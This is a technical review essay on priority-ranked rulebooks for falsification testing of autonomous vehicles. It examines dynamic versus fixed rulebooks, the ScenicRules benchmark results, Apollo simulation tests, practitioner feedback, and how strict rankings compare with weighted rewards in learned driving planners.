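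A household robot fetches a box of documents while a person tidies clothes nearby, and later delivers it to that person in another room. The top rule while fetching the box is to keep away from the person, but the robot must approach them to deliver it. The delivery scores imply that the robot didn't reach the person in any of the 600 runs. This may be because the approach rule, as printed, requires the distance to the goal to fall to exactly zero.

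### Dynamic against fixed rulebooks

To test whether dynamic rulebooks help, Chang and colleagues merged each driving scenario's rulebooks into one by hand and ran the same sampler with it. In the blocked lane, they gave the two rules equal rank. For the lane change, they kept all four rules and the two original priorities. For the intersection, they put the pedestrian first, followed by the cars, the drivable area, the goals and the lane centre. They left out the robot because they considered its rules impossible to merge.

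The setup was the same as in the sampler comparison, with 900 runs per driving segment and five buckets per parameter. The last column repeats the Halton sampler's averages.

| Segment | Counterexamples, dynamic | Counterexamples, fixed | Average error value, dynamic | Average error value, fixed | Average error value, Halton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked lane, approach | 31.3% | 5.7% | 0.313 | 0.057 | 0.100 |
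| Blocked lane, passing | 100% | 100% | 0.725 | 0.673 | 0.516 |
| Blocked lane, return | 57.1% | 35.7% | 0.571 | 0.357 | 0.299 |
| Lane change, before | 73.9% | 57.8% | 0.351 | 0.301 | 0.289 |
| Lane change, after | 51.4% | 42.6% | 0.471 | 0.284 | 0.297 |
| Intersection, approach | 99.0% | 98.3% | 0.547 | 0.530 | 0.524 |
| Intersection, turn | 98.0% | 96.3% | 0.819 | 0.719 | 0.760 |
| Intersection, driving on | 62.0% | 62.0% | 0.302 | 0.215 | 0.251 |

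The dynamic rulebook has the higher average in all eight segments. The worst failure found was equally severe under both, so the advantage of the dynamic rulebook is that searches find serious failures more often.

The fixed rulebook is a weak baseline. In four of the eight segments, the search that used it had a lower average than the Halton sampler, which does not learn. The approach to the stalled car shows why this can happen. The ego vehicle has to cross the line to get past and, judging by the scores, it did so in every run. The lane rule, judged over the whole drive, therefore gives the fixed search no information. The search can learn only from the obstacle rule, which is broken by swerving late. But the failures that count in the approach are early swerves, so the fixed search probably learned to avoid them. In the passing segment, where late swerves do count, the two searches were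 much closer, with 58.8 percent of runs breaking both rules under the dynamic rulebook and 50.9 percent under the fixed one.

The search also sets the distance at which the ego vehicle begins its lane change, so a counterexample in the approach may show little more than the effect of an early lane change that the search itself chose.

Chang and colleagues don't say which rulebook they used to score the runs of the fixed search, and the percentages would be hard to compare if each search was scored with a different one. They probably scored both with the dynamic rulebook, even though the two searches seem to have had different targets. In the passing segment, that rulebook gives the obstacle rule a weight of 2 and the lane rule a weight of 1, so a lane violation alone scores a third. This gives the fixed search an average of 0.509 + 0.491/3 = 0.673, which matches the table. The equal weights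 of the merged rulebook would give 0.755.

The sampler doesn't explain the advantage, because the bandit sampler also did better with the dynamic rulebook, in six of eight segments. The number of searches may explain more of it. For the lane change, Chang and colleagues also report the single sampler, which uses the dynamic rulebook but runs only one search:

| Lane-change segment | Dynamic, separate samplers | Dynamic, single sampler | Fixed |
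|---|---|---|---|
| Before, average error value | 0.351 | 0.303 | 0.301 |
| After, average error value | 0.471 | 0.351 | 0.284 |
| Before, counterexamples | 73.9% | 64.1% | 57.8% |
| After, counterexamples | 51.4% | 36.6% | 42.6% |

In the segment before the lane change, the dynamic rulebook lost almost all of its lead over the fixed rulebook in average error value when it used a single sampler. After the lane change, its average was still higher, but its share of counterexamples was lower. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from searching each part of the drive separately. Chang and colleagues don't say whether the fixed search also had 900 runs for each segment or 900 in all. If it had 900 in all, the separate samplers used two or three times as much simulation.

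None of these results tests a reversal of priorities. The blocked lane is the only scenario in which two rules swap priority, and the swap can't affect the results there. In the passing segment, 41 percent of runs came within the switching distance without breaking the obstacle rule, so the safe distance must be shorter than the switching distance. The car is therefore too far away to break the obstacle rule at any point in the approach, whatever the rule's rank. The software may not have scored that rule in the approach, since with both rules in the rulebook a lane violation would have scored two thirds and the average would have been 0.209 instead of 0.313.

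The experiments are good evidence for scoring each part of a drive separately, and for searching each part that way when the budget allows. Whether a falsifier benefits when two rules swap priority during a run is still untested.

### The same thing with conditions

An engineer can also express most dynamic rulebooks as fixed ones. Censi and colleagues let a rule be any function of a run, so a rule can include a condition, such as "stay in the lane while the obstacle is more than 20 metres ahead". The engineer makes one copy of each rule for each segment in which it appears, keeps the priorities within each segment, and adds none between segments. This gives five rules for the blocked lane. One run is then at least as good as another exactly when it is at least as good in every segment, because only a higher rule from the same segment can outweigh a rule.

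This also removes the robot's contradiction, because "keep away from the person until you have the box" and "reach the person once you have it" can be in the same rulebook. Chang and colleagues are right that the original two rules can't be merged, but that is because they lack these conditions, not because the order is fixed. The layered exceptions that Manas and colleagues describe work in a similar way.

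The conditional version has the advantage that an engineer can add priorities between segments, and so rank hitting the stalled car as worse than crossing the line too early or returning too late. This would correct the comparison that came out wrong with averages.

But a single fixed rulebook becomes long. The intersection scenario would need 16 conditional rules, and three short rulebooks are easier to read and dispute. The intersection manager would need rules for every car that might arrive, so it is more natural to build its rulebook from each run. A single rulebook also wouldn't make the sampler search each part of the drive in turn, and most of the measured gain seems to come from searching this way.

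### Choosing the switching distance

The engineer who writes the transition function chooses the thresholds. Chang and colleagues don't give the switching distance or report how the results change with it. Suppose the ego vehicle crosses the line 25 metres before the stalled car and returns to its lane 25 metres after it. With a switching distance of 30 metres, it breaks the lane rule only while passing, when that rule ranks lower. With a switching distance of 20 metres, the same drive breaks the lane rule in all three segments, including the two where that rule ranks highest.

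A fixed switching distance also doesn't account for a car's speed. If a smooth lane change takes 3 seconds, it covers 18 metres at 6 metres per second and 45 metres at 15. With a switching distance of 20 metres, the faster car would have to swerve sharply or break the top rule of the approach. A threshold in seconds would adjust for speed, but distances are still common. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) ranks right-of-way rules by hand-set priorities, and its rule on emergency vehicles has a threshold of 20 metres, which an ambulance at 20 metres per second covers in one second.

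A falsifier can determine exactly when the car crossed the threshold because it scores a finished run, whereas a car on the road has to estimate this from its sensors. In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained a driving policy on blocked lanes and reduced the penalty for leaving the lane near the obstacle. They used the simulator's exact data to decide when to reduce the penalty, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

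### Runs that hover at the threshold

In the blocked lane, the obstacle rule disappears when the distance to the obstacle grows beyond the switching distance again. This works for a stalled car, because the ego vehicle can increase that distance only by passing the car or reversing. But suppose the obstacle is a slow tractor and the switching distance is 20 metres. The ego vehicle closes to 19 metres, then the tractor speeds up a little and the gap widens to 21, so the obstacle rule disappears. If the ego vehicle then runs into the back of the tractor in its own lane, the monitor records no violation. The switch should also depend on whether the obstacle is behind the ego vehicle.

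In other scenarios, a run may cross a threshold many times and split into many short segments. Separate samplers can't handle this because they need a known sequence. For the single sampler, the extra segments dilute the average. A crash that breaks every rule in one segment, with no violations elsewhere, counts as 0.5 in a run of two segments and 0.1 in a run of ten. A pair of thresholds would prevent most of the extra segments, for example by switching to the passing rulebook at 20 metres and leaving it only at 25. Dynamic rulebooks allow such a pair because the transition function depends on the current rulebook.

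Some boundaries are not numeric, and testers can deliberately target cases near them. *DriveCombo* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about traffic rules, includes instructions for writing test cases in borderline conditions, where the system has to decide whether a rule applies. A falsifier could similarly search for runs that end a segment just short of a threshold.

### Failures with an earlier cause

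A violation is assigned to the segment in which it occurs, though its cause may lie in an earlier one. Suppose the ego vehicle approaches an obstacle at 15 metres per second and can brake at 3.5 metres per second squared, like nuTonomy's research car, so it needs 32 metres to stop. If the switching distance is 20 metres, braking alone can no longer prevent a crash when the obstacle rule becomes the highest priority. The crash is recorded in the passing segment, where the software may have done all it could, and no violation is recorded in the approach segment.

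The search can still find such crashes. The passing sampler chooses the parameters of the whole run, including the approach speed, so it can learn that fast approaches lead to crashes. The segment labels are less useful to the engineer who has to fix the car. To check a label, the engineer can restart the simulation at the beginning of the failed segment and test whether any manoeuvre avoids the crash, since if none does, the fault lies earlier in the drive.

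The end of a manoeuvre deserves the same attention. Bogdoll and colleagues found that in most of its failures, their policy had steered back into its lane too early.

Some runs also never reach a later segment. The worst runs in the approach never got to the intersection, so they have no turn to score. Chang and colleagues don't say what the turn's sampler receives from such a run. If the run counts as free of violations, the sampler will move away from parameters that block the car early. That is reasonable for a search about turning, but the resulting average depends partly on how often the car reaches the turn. Chang and colleagues note that a single sampler can implicitly account for such dependencies, though it records less about each segment.

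### Rulebook research since 2024

Later work has mostly kept to fixed rulebooks. In the 2026 benchmark, Chang and colleagues reuse the error value and fit priorities to whole scenarios, but keep the order fixed throughout a run. Their list of future directions includes more rules, several interacting agents and more advanced driving systems, but not priorities that change over time. The ScenicRules manual offers two sample rulebooks, one for scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists and one for those without. VerifAI's documentation on multiple objectives describes a single priority graph. The 2026 theory papers by Wongpiromsarn and Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, along with *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, all define a rulebook as a set of rules with one priority order.

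Running time may be one reason. The benchmark has 227 scenario programs with 30 runs each, which takes about 38 hours per driving system at 20 seconds a run. With three segments and a sampler for each, the same test would take nearly five days. Still, if the ambulance on duty in the benchmark's own example received its emergency call halfway through a run, progress should move above road compliance at that moment, and no single order of the rule groups would be right for the whole drive.

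## What the ScenicRules experiments found

ScenicRules, released by Chang and colleagues in February 2026, is the most complete application of ranked falsification so far. It combines the 19 rules and their ranked groups with a collection of scenario programs. Chang and colleagues used it to search for failures in two driving agents, running each agent 30 times on each of 227 programs, or 6,810 runs per agent.

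### A hundred programs out of thousands

Most of the programs describe ordinary traffic. A generator writes these in Scenic from an engineer's specification of the map, the ego vehicle's manoeuvre, and the type, position and manoeuvre of every other road user. Another car can be ahead, behind, in a faster or slower lane, in an opposing lane, or in a lane that crosses the ego vehicle's path. It can go straight, turn, change lanes or follow its lane. A pedestrian can cross the street or walk along the pavement.

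With up to three other road users, there are over a million combinations, so Chang and colleagues selected a sample. They write each program as a list of features. The list [3, A, 1, C, 2] means that the ego vehicle turns right (3), a car ahead of it (A) goes straight (1), and a car in the faster lane (C) turns left (2). The distance between two programs is the Hamming distance, the number of entries in which their lists differ.

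In a second program, [1, C, 2, A, 3], the ego vehicle goes straight, a car in the faster lane turns left, and a car ahead turns right. Compared entry by entry, it differs from the first program in all five places, but the order in which a program lists the other cars doesn't matter. Swapping the two cars gives [1, A, 3, C, 2], which differs from the first program only in the first and third entries. The distance is the smallest number of differing entries over all such orders, so here it is 2.

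The selection method, greedy k-center, repeatedly adds the program farthest from those already selected. Chang and colleagues used it to pick 100 programs from the 1,616 feasible ones with two other cars, and another 100 from the 3,232 that also have a pedestrian. In both cases, every unselected program was within a distance of 2 of a selected one. The selections also included every ego manoeuvre and every combination of position and manoeuvre for the other cars.

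A distance of 2 can be an important difference, because a single entry can decide whether two cars' paths cross. For example, an oncoming car that drives straight past the ego vehicle differs in only one entry from one that turns left in front of it. The coverage figures also leave out how the ego vehicle's manoeuvre combines with another car's, which largely determines whether they conflict.

Chang and colleagues borrow the idea from machine learning, where a small selection of data is good if a model trained on it performs about as well as one trained on all the data. The equivalent test here would be to run the unselected programs and check whether an agent fails on them in the same ways as on the selected ones. For the 1,516 unselected programs with two other cars, that would take ten and a half days per agent at 20 seconds a run. They report neither this test nor a comparison with 100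 programs picked at random, though their software can also pick programs that way. According to the *Scenarios* page of the ScenicRules documentation, the benchmark now has a third set of 100 programs, with three other cars, which the published tests did not use.

The generator doesn't target any particular rule. *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a benchmark for obeying traffic signs, argues that random placement rarely tests the intended rule because conflicting traffic may never appear, so it builds each scene around the rule. For example, it releases a convoy onto the main road just as the ego vehicle arrives, or picks a destination for which the forbidden road is the shortest route. In Chang and colleagues' example ScenicRules program, the sampler controls the other cars' speeds, but their starting positions are random. A car travelling at 8 metres per second reaches the intersection 1.25 seconds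 earlier if it starts 10 metres closer, so the same parameter values could produce a crash in one run and no crash in the next.

### Crashes rebuilt from reports

The other 27 programs recreate situations from California Department of Motor Vehicles reports on crashes involving autonomous vehicles. Ordinary traffic rarely includes extreme events such as a car ahead braking with full force. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, turns a one-paragraph summary of each report into a Scenic program in about 30 seconds, using a prompt that explains Scenic's syntax and includes a few worked examples. A person then corrects the program, usually with only minor changes.

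The prompt requires every scenario to use the same town map, so the programs reproduce the movements in a crash but not the street where it happened. The remaining errors mostly concern positions and complex behaviour, which distinguish one crash from another. Chang and colleagues don't measure how closely the finished programs match the reports. *Chat2Scenic* (2026) uses language models to write Scenic programs for 123 situations from crash data, United Nations vehicle regulations and a CARLA competition. It checks whether the programs run and has people assess their content. The 27 crash programs would benefit from the same assessment.

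### Two agents and their scores

The first agent is a rule-based planner that adjusts its steering and speed to follow a given path. The second is the policy that comes with MetaDrive, trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. All runs took place in MetaDrive, and a bandit sampler chose the parameters. The table gives normalised error values.

| Programs | Agent | Average error value | Highest error value | Counterexamples | Distinct combinations of broken rules |
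|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, cars only | rule-based | 0.127 | 0.979 | 76.6% | 168 |
| | PPO | 0.134 | 0.995 | 96.9% | 205 |
| Ordinary, with pedestrian | rule-based | 0.124 | 0.979 | 86.4% | 291 |
| | PPO | 0.161 | 0.933 | 97.7% | 350 |
| Crash reports, vehicles only | rule-based | 0.470 | 0.999 | 99.3% | 144 |
| | PPO | 0.252 | 0.979 | 96.5% | 100 |
| Crash reports, with pedestrians or cyclists | rule-based | 0.265 | 0.658 | 98.0% | 32 |
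| | PPO | 0.105 | 0.657 | 92.7% | 40 |

The counterexample ratios are high but not very informative, because they count harsh braking the same as a crash. On the vehicle-only crash programs, the rule-based agent and the PPO policy have almost the same ratio, but the rule-based agent's average error value is nearly twice as high. On ordinary traffic without pedestrians, the PPO policy breaks at least one rule far more often, though the two agents' average error values are almost equal.

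The lowest ratio comes from the rule-based agent, which broke no rules in 23.4 percent of its runs on those ordinary programs. The printed formula implies that any drift from the centreline is a violation, which would make such runs impossible. The software must therefore apply a tolerance that Chang and colleagues don't state.

Average error values are more informative, but they are hard to translate into crashes. Suppose the 14 rules that apply without pedestrians or cyclists formed a strict chain. Breaking only the top rule would give 8,192/16,383, just over one half, and breaking all the others would give just under one half. The rule-based agent's average of 0.470 could then mean that 94 percent of runs broke the top rule and nothing else. It could also mean that only a few extreme runs broke the top rule, while most runs broke nearly everything below it. The benchmark's rulebook is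 not a chain, because rules can share a level, as ScenicRules' *Rulebooks* describes, so even the dividing line at one half is not exact. A collision rate would distinguish between these cases, but Chang and colleagues don't report one.

A high error value doesn't imply that an agent broke nearly all the rules, though ScenicRules interprets the highest values that way. In a chain of 14 rules, a run that breaks the top five, the seventh and the ninth scores 0.979 while keeping the other seven. The software can compare two runs directly by the rulebook and report when the rulebook doesn't rank them, which would have been a safer way to pick out the worst runs.

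Minor rules can also inflate the number of distinct combinations. If the five minor rules (lane centring, progress and three comfort rules) can each be broken or kept independently, a single kind of crash produces 32 combinations. Six kinds of serious failure would then be enough to account for all 168 in the first row. A run can also break two rules that don't conflict, so the large numbers need not be a sign of trade-offs between rules, as Chang and colleagues take them to be.

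The PPO policy broke every rule at least once in each of the four sets. The rule-based agent broke 13 of 14 rules in the sets without pedestrians or cyclists and 18 of 19 in the others. Chang and colleagues don't name the rule it didn't break. The speed limit is a good candidate, because the printed programs never give that agent a target speed above 11 metres per second, or about 40 kilometres per hour.

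The scenarios recreated from crash reports were harder than ordinary traffic for the rule-based agent but not consistently for the PPO policy. A situation that led one company's car to crash need not be difficult for a different driver. On the programs with pedestrians or cyclists, the PPO policy's average fell from 0.161 in ordinary traffic to 0.105 in the recreated crashes.

Some failures of the rule-based agent may come from the settings the search gives it rather than from its driving. In the printed example, the search sets the agent's target speed, its braking force and the distance at which it starts to brake. The speed can be as high as 11 metres per second and the distance as short as 6 metres. At those two limits, the agent would have to brake at more than 10 metres per second squared to stop for a stationary car, which most cars cannot do.

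### One intersection, two failures

The two runs described earlier come from one benchmark program, in which an oncoming car turns left across the ego vehicle's path. In the first run, the ego vehicle collides and breaks the rules on vehicle collisions, front clearance and time to collision. In the second, it swerves and avoids the crash but breaks the rules on the drivable area, the correct side of the road and lane keeping.

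Each run breaks three rules, so a search that counted broken rules would treat the two runs as equally bad. Pareto dominance couldn't rank them either, since each breaks rules the other keeps. The rulebook ranks the crash as the more serious failure because collision avoidance has the highest priority.

Chang and colleagues describe the ego vehicle in the first run as failing to yield. Ordinary traffic law, however, requires the car turning left to give way, and none of the 19 rules covers right of way. The other cars in the printed example follow their paths at a set speed without reacting to the ego vehicle, and the pedestrian walks without looking. Newer specifications in the documentation give each surrounding car a "conservative" or "aggressive" strategy, which may make the traffic more realistic.

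Chang and colleagues also don't say which agent drove which run. A planner that follows a fixed path is unlikely to swerve off it, so the PPO policy probably drove the second run. If the rule-based agent drove the first, the two runs differ in driver as well as in parameters.

### What the benchmark has not yet tested

The largest gap is that Chang and colleagues publish results only for the bandit, although ScenicRules also offers random, Halton and cross-entropy sampling. If random sampling had produced similar error values, the ranking would not have helped find these failures, though it would still help sort them. The bandit also adapts to each agent, so the two agents faced different sets of runs, and the table can't show which drives better.

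Neither agent resembles a current driving system. Users can connect their own system by writing a Python class that returns throttle, brake and steering, but according to the manual, the developers worked mainly with MetaDrive. A planner that drives from camera images would probably need the more realistic CARLA, which the software also supports.

Chang and colleagues didn't try any of the failures on a real car. *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (2021) does list choosing tests for a physical track among earlier uses of VerifAI, one of the tools underlying ScenicRules. A short search in October 2026 found no study by another group that uses ScenicRules. The benchmark is only eight months old, and its licence lets anyone use it.

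### Testing Apollo in 2021

Viswanadha, Indaheng and colleagues (2021) had earlier used the same tools to test a more realistic target, Baidu's Apollo 6.0, in the LGSVL simulator (*Addressing the IEEE AV Test Challenge with SCENIC and VERIFAI*). They wrote ten scenario programs from situations described by the US road safety agency and ran each for 30 minutes with the Halton sampler and 30 minutes with the bandit.

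The experiments tested Apollo against four rules, with no stated priorities among them, and searched for runs that broke as many as possible at once. Apollo had to keep its centre at least 5 metres from every other vehicle's, stay at least 2 seconds away from coming that close, move at least 11 metres, and average no more than half a metre from the lane centre. The table shows how many runs broke the distance rule.

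| Situation | Halton | Bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change or merge | 52 of 52 | 56 of 56 |
| Following a car | 9 of 56 | 11 of 53 |
| Parallel parking | 51 of 51 | 52 of 52 |
| School bus | 55 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Oncoming car drifts into the lane | 30 of 76 | 47 of 53 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 54 of 61 | 50 of 60 |
| Going straight, oncoming car turns left | 0 of 61 | 0 of 58 |
| Left turn, car crosses from the side | 0 of 57 | 0 of 56 |
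| Right turn, car passes from the side | 0 of 55 | 0 of 53 |
| Left turn, pedestrian crosses | 5 of 60 | 0 of 58 |

In the rows where nearly every run failed, the failures are due as much to the rule as to the driver. The centres of two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are about 3.5 metres apart, so ordinary overtaking breaks a rule that requires 5 metres between centres.

The rows of zeros are no more reliable. Apollo often got stuck at stop signs and never finished its turn, and a car that never enters the intersection can't come close to anyone in it. The progress rule was supposed to catch idle cars, but a car can drive 11 metres on the approach and still stop before the intersection. The row in which an oncoming car turns left covers the same situation as the two ScenicRules runs above, so Apollo may have got zeros there only because it was waiting.

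Viswanadha and colleagues learned the most by watching the simulations. They saw Apollo ignore pedestrians that its own display showed, stop far beyond the white line, and sometimes fail to request a route, so that it barely moved. None of their four rules covers stop lines, so the scores could not have revealed that fault. They also report a few dozen collisions with the car in front, but only 20 runs in the table came within 5 metres, so the total must include runs that are not in the table. *ViSTA* (2021), from another team in the same competition, also found several problems in Apollo using handwritten and generated tests.

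The bandit sampler showed no clear advantage over the Halton sequence. It broke the distance rule in 48.7 percent of its runs, and the Halton sequence did so in 43.5 percent, but without the program in which an oncoming car drifts into the lane, the shares were 44.5 and 44.1 percent. Viswanadha and colleagues suspect that the bandit's 52 to 60 runs per program were too few to learn from. ScenicRules allows only 30 runs per program, and some of its programs have seven parameters to search, so its sampler may have learned little too.

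ScenicRules measured coverage of the parameter space in eight programs, and Halton sampling covered it better than the bandit in all of them. Coverage is measured as the smallest radius at which balls around the tested points fill the whole space, so a smaller radius means smaller gaps. For the drifting car, the radius was 0.903 for Halton and 49.976 for the bandit, but 49.976 is probably not a real measurement. The published values all fit a search that repeatedly halves the range from 0 to 50, and such a search would stop at 49.976 if no radius in the range were large enough.

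### What practitioners say

Nissan helped fund ScenicRules, and nuTonomy used a rulebook in its own software, but evidence that other companies have adopted the search tools is harder to find. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked 21 practitioners at one car company what obstacles such testing methods face. The practitioners assessed 17 papers, 16 of them on generating critical driving situations. None of the 17 uses Scenic or rulebooks, so the practitioners' comments apply to ScenicRules only by analogy.

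Their main worry was whether simulated situations represent real driving, and they noted that even simple cases have many parameters. They were sceptical of two methods that search for violations of several requirements at once, questioning the choice of requirements and whether the results were plausible. For example, a search that only tries to make a car speed might produce situations that never occur on a road. They valued a method that calculates the hardest situations a car can still handle, but ScenicRules doesn't calculate these.

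Other obstacles were practical. Many of the company's scenarios are recordings of real drives that engineers can't freely modify, and its infrastructure doesn't yet support large-scale simulation with arbitrary changes. Methods that chain several tools also take a lot of work to integrate. ScenicRules would have the same problem, since it needs Scenic programs, a simulator, a sampler and a rulebook.

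The practitioners also asked for a common framework for comparing testing methods. A shared set of programs and rules like ScenicRules could provide part of one if its developers published results for several searches on the same agents. When the practitioners rated 12 open problems, they gave the highest scores to two about end-to-end systems, in which a single trained model turns sensor data into driving decisions. The two problems were how this design changes testing and how to argue that the testing is complete. Song and colleagues found only one paper on the second, and conclude that nobody has settled how to set a coverage target or relate it to safety. A distance of at most 2 between scenario programs is a kind of coverage figure, but it measures how similar the descriptions are. A safety case would also have to show that the car behaves similarly.

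The practitioners' comment on a method for finding deadlocks, in which several cars wait for one another indefinitely, supports ranking failures. They considered deadlocks less critical than collisions and not a current priority, so they already order failures by importance, as a rulebook does, without writing the order down. However, they based these opinions on workshop presentations of the papers, not on trying the tools.

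## Ranked rules and learned planners

A falsifier can rank the failures of any driving system, even one whose priorities are unknown. Repairing the failures is harder because the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, has to follow the ranking. Engineers can code the ranking into a hand-written planner, but a learned planner gets its behaviour from recorded drives or rewards and has no explicit list of priorities.

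### Where a trained planner's priorities come from

A planner that learns by imitation copies recorded human drivers. A recording contains the driver's path but not the alternatives she rejected or her reasons. If she crossed the centre line beside a parked van, she may have put progress above lane keeping, or she may have seen a door opening. Most driving also involves no conflict between rules, so little of the data carries information about priorities.

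Judging planners by their resemblance to a recording also distorts the results. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) give the example of two cars on an empty two-lane road, one repeating the recorded drive and the other making the same movements in the neighbouring lane. They drive equally well, but any rule that measures distance from the recorded path scores them differently. Compared with the recorded humans, the paper's own planner scored 10.1 percentage points lower on two rules of this kind and only 0.04 points lower on average across sixteen safety and traffic-law rules. Averaged over all 25 rules in the evaluation, the planner was behind the human in 44 of 150 scenarios and ahead in 32. On the sixteen rules alone, it was behind in 30 and ahead in 34.

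In reinforcement learning, the priorities come from a reward, usually a sum of points for progress and penalties for crashes, leaving the road and harsh braking. The PPO policy in the ScenicRules tests and Bogdoll and colleagues' policy for blocked lanes were both trained this way. Every such sum sets how much of one requirement can be traded for another, even if its designer didn't intend to.

Benchmark scores can also trade collisions for gains on less important objectives. A score in the style of nuPlan, a widely used planning benchmark, multiplies the result of checks for collisions and leaving the road by a weighted sum of progress, comfort and speed-limit terms. NAVSIM, a related benchmark, has a score of the same general form. The multiplication resembles a strict priority, since a collision reduces the score for that scenario to zero. But developers compare planners by their average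 over many scenarios, so higher scores in some scenarios can make up for collisions in others. Suppose one planner never collides and scores 0.90 in every scenario, while another collides in 1 percent of scenarios and scores 0.95 in the rest. The second planner has the higher average, 0.94 compared with 0.90, and would keep its lead until it collided in about 5 percent of scenarios.

### How large the weight has to be

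For a car waiting behind a stalled one, passing might gain 60 metres of progress but carry a 2 percent chance of a collision. If the reward is one point per metre, minus a penalty W for a collision, passing is worth 60 − 0.02W points on average and waiting is worth zero. With a penalty of 1,000 points, passing is worth 40 points, so a planner that maximises the expected reward will pass. A planner that ranks collision risk above progress will wait.

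The penalty must exceed 3,000 to reverse the planner's choice. In general it must exceed the gain in progress divided by the chance of a collision:

| Chance of a collision | Penalty needed, 60 m gain | Penalty needed, 600 m gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 60,000 | 600,000 |
| 0.001% | 6 million | 60 million |

No finite penalty would work for every row that could be added to this table. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026) makes the same point with a delivery robot that should keep off lawns but must above all avoid kerbs it can't climb. A long route can build up a much larger lawn penalty than a short one, so a kerb weight that is large enough for the short route may be too small for the long one.

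Very large penalties also make training harder. If a policy collides in 0.1 percent of its training drives and each collision subtracts a million points from the reward, collisions alone give the reward a standard deviation of about 31,600 points per drive. A smoother ride might be worth about one point. Measuring the average reward to within about one point would take roughly a billion drives, so the policy can hardly learn from the comfort term.

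### When weights can reproduce a ranking

If every rule's score is a whole number from 0 to R, a weighted sum can match a strict ranking of rules exactly. The lowest rule gets weight 1, the next R + 1, the next (R + 1)², and so on. One point on any rule then outweighs the worst possible scores on all lower rules combined. For rules with only two outcomes, R is 1 and the weights are 1, 2, 4 and 8, the error weights Chang and colleagues used in their 2024 sampler.

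When scores vary continuously, no function can combine them into a single number that preserves the rules' priority order. Suppose one could. For each value of the top score, take two runs that differ only on the lower rule. Their numbers are the ends of an interval, and the intervals for different top scores can't overlap. Each interval would have to contain a different fraction, but there are more possible top scores than fractions. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) reviews the cases in which equivalent weights do exist. These need special assumptions, such as linear or convex problems or rules with yes-or-no outcomes.

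Strict ranking of continuous scores also has the practical fault noted earlier, that a negligible difference on a higher rule outweighs any difference on the rules below it. The car behind the stalled one would wait even if the chance of a collision were one in a billion. This is tolerable in a falsifier, where it only affects which of two bad runs is listed first, but a planner has to act on the comparison many times a minute.

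### Tolerance bands and what they cost

The usual remedy is to ignore small differences on a higher rule, and there are several ways to do it.

Halder and colleagues divide each rule's scores into fixed intervals and treat all scores in one interval as equal. Speeding by 0.5 or 1 kilometre per hour would count the same, while speeding by 10 would count as much worse. Unlike the proportional tolerance discussed earlier, fixed intervals keep the ranking transitive. But they separate similar scores that fall on either side of a boundary. If the intervals are 2 kilometres per hour wide, exceeding the limit by 1.9 and by 2.1 count as different, while 0.1 and 1.9 count as the same.

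In Jia and How's method, the robot compares several possible paths, keeps those whose cost on the top objective is within a set tolerance of the lowest, and then compares the remaining paths on the next objective. This has no fixed edges, but adding a path that the robot doesn't choose can change which path it does choose. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1, path A costs 0.05 on the top objective and 10 on the next, and path B costs 0.14 and 2. Both are within the limit of 0.15, so the robot chooses B for its lower cost on the second objective. Adding path C, which costs 0 and 20, lowers the limit to 0.10. This eliminates B, and the robot chooses A.

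Wongpiromsarn sets one threshold for each rule and ignores all differences below it. She proves that if any path stays within every threshold, the best paths are exactly those that do. These paths all tie, so the ranking does not favor the one with the most room to spare. An engineer who wants a larger margin has to add another, lower-ranked rule.

Someone must choose and defend the numbers for all these bands, much like the weights the bands replace. But each number is in the units of its own rule, so an engineer can argue about whether 10 centimetres of clearance matters without deciding how many metres of progress it is worth.

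### Rounding scores and planning with one number

Fixed intervals also solve the problem of the missing function, because rounded scores move in whole steps. In the example by Halder and colleagues, a broken-down car blocks the lane. Collision avoidance ranks above progress, which ranks above lane keeping. The collision score has two levels, progress has seven and lane keeping has four, so they need one, three and two binary digits. Writing the digits side by side, highest rule first, gives a single number for each path:

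| Path | Collision | Progress | Lane | Combined number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes and doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Passes, gets slightly further, doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in its lane, makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hits the broken-down car | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

Before rounding, the path that gets slightly further ranks above the other path that doesn't return. After rounding, the two tie on progress, and the lane rule reverses their order.

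This path is best only if progress ranks above lane keeping. The baseline order in ScenicRules ranks progress last, so a planner that followed it would wait behind the broken-down car for as long as the car stayed there. A ranking that works well for sorting failures can therefore be a poor guide for driving.

The encoding would also suit a falsifier. Splitting a collision rule into three rules, one for each level of impact speed, adds three binary digits to the error value. A single score with four levels, including zero, needs only two digits and keeps the same ranking.

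The planner by Halder and colleagues samples many sequences of steering and acceleration, simulates each one, moves towards the sequences with the lowest numbers and samples again in a narrower range. They first measured the error from rounding on 10,000 random problems with eight rules each. The extra violation compared with the exact ranked solution fell steadily as the intervals became finer. In one problem with five intervals per rule, the rounded planner broke the second rule more than it had to and so kept the third, which the exact solution broke. This counts as an error in the test, though the intervals are meant to allow this kind of trade. Making the intervals finer removes the error but also brings back the original oversensitivity.

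A later experiment applied 12 rules to 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of traffic situations for testing planners. Two rules had yes-or-no scores and ten had 31 levels of violation, so encoding all 12 scores takes 52 binary digits. A standard double-precision number holds 53 binary digits exactly, so adding another graded rule would require higher-precision arithmetic, which is readily available.

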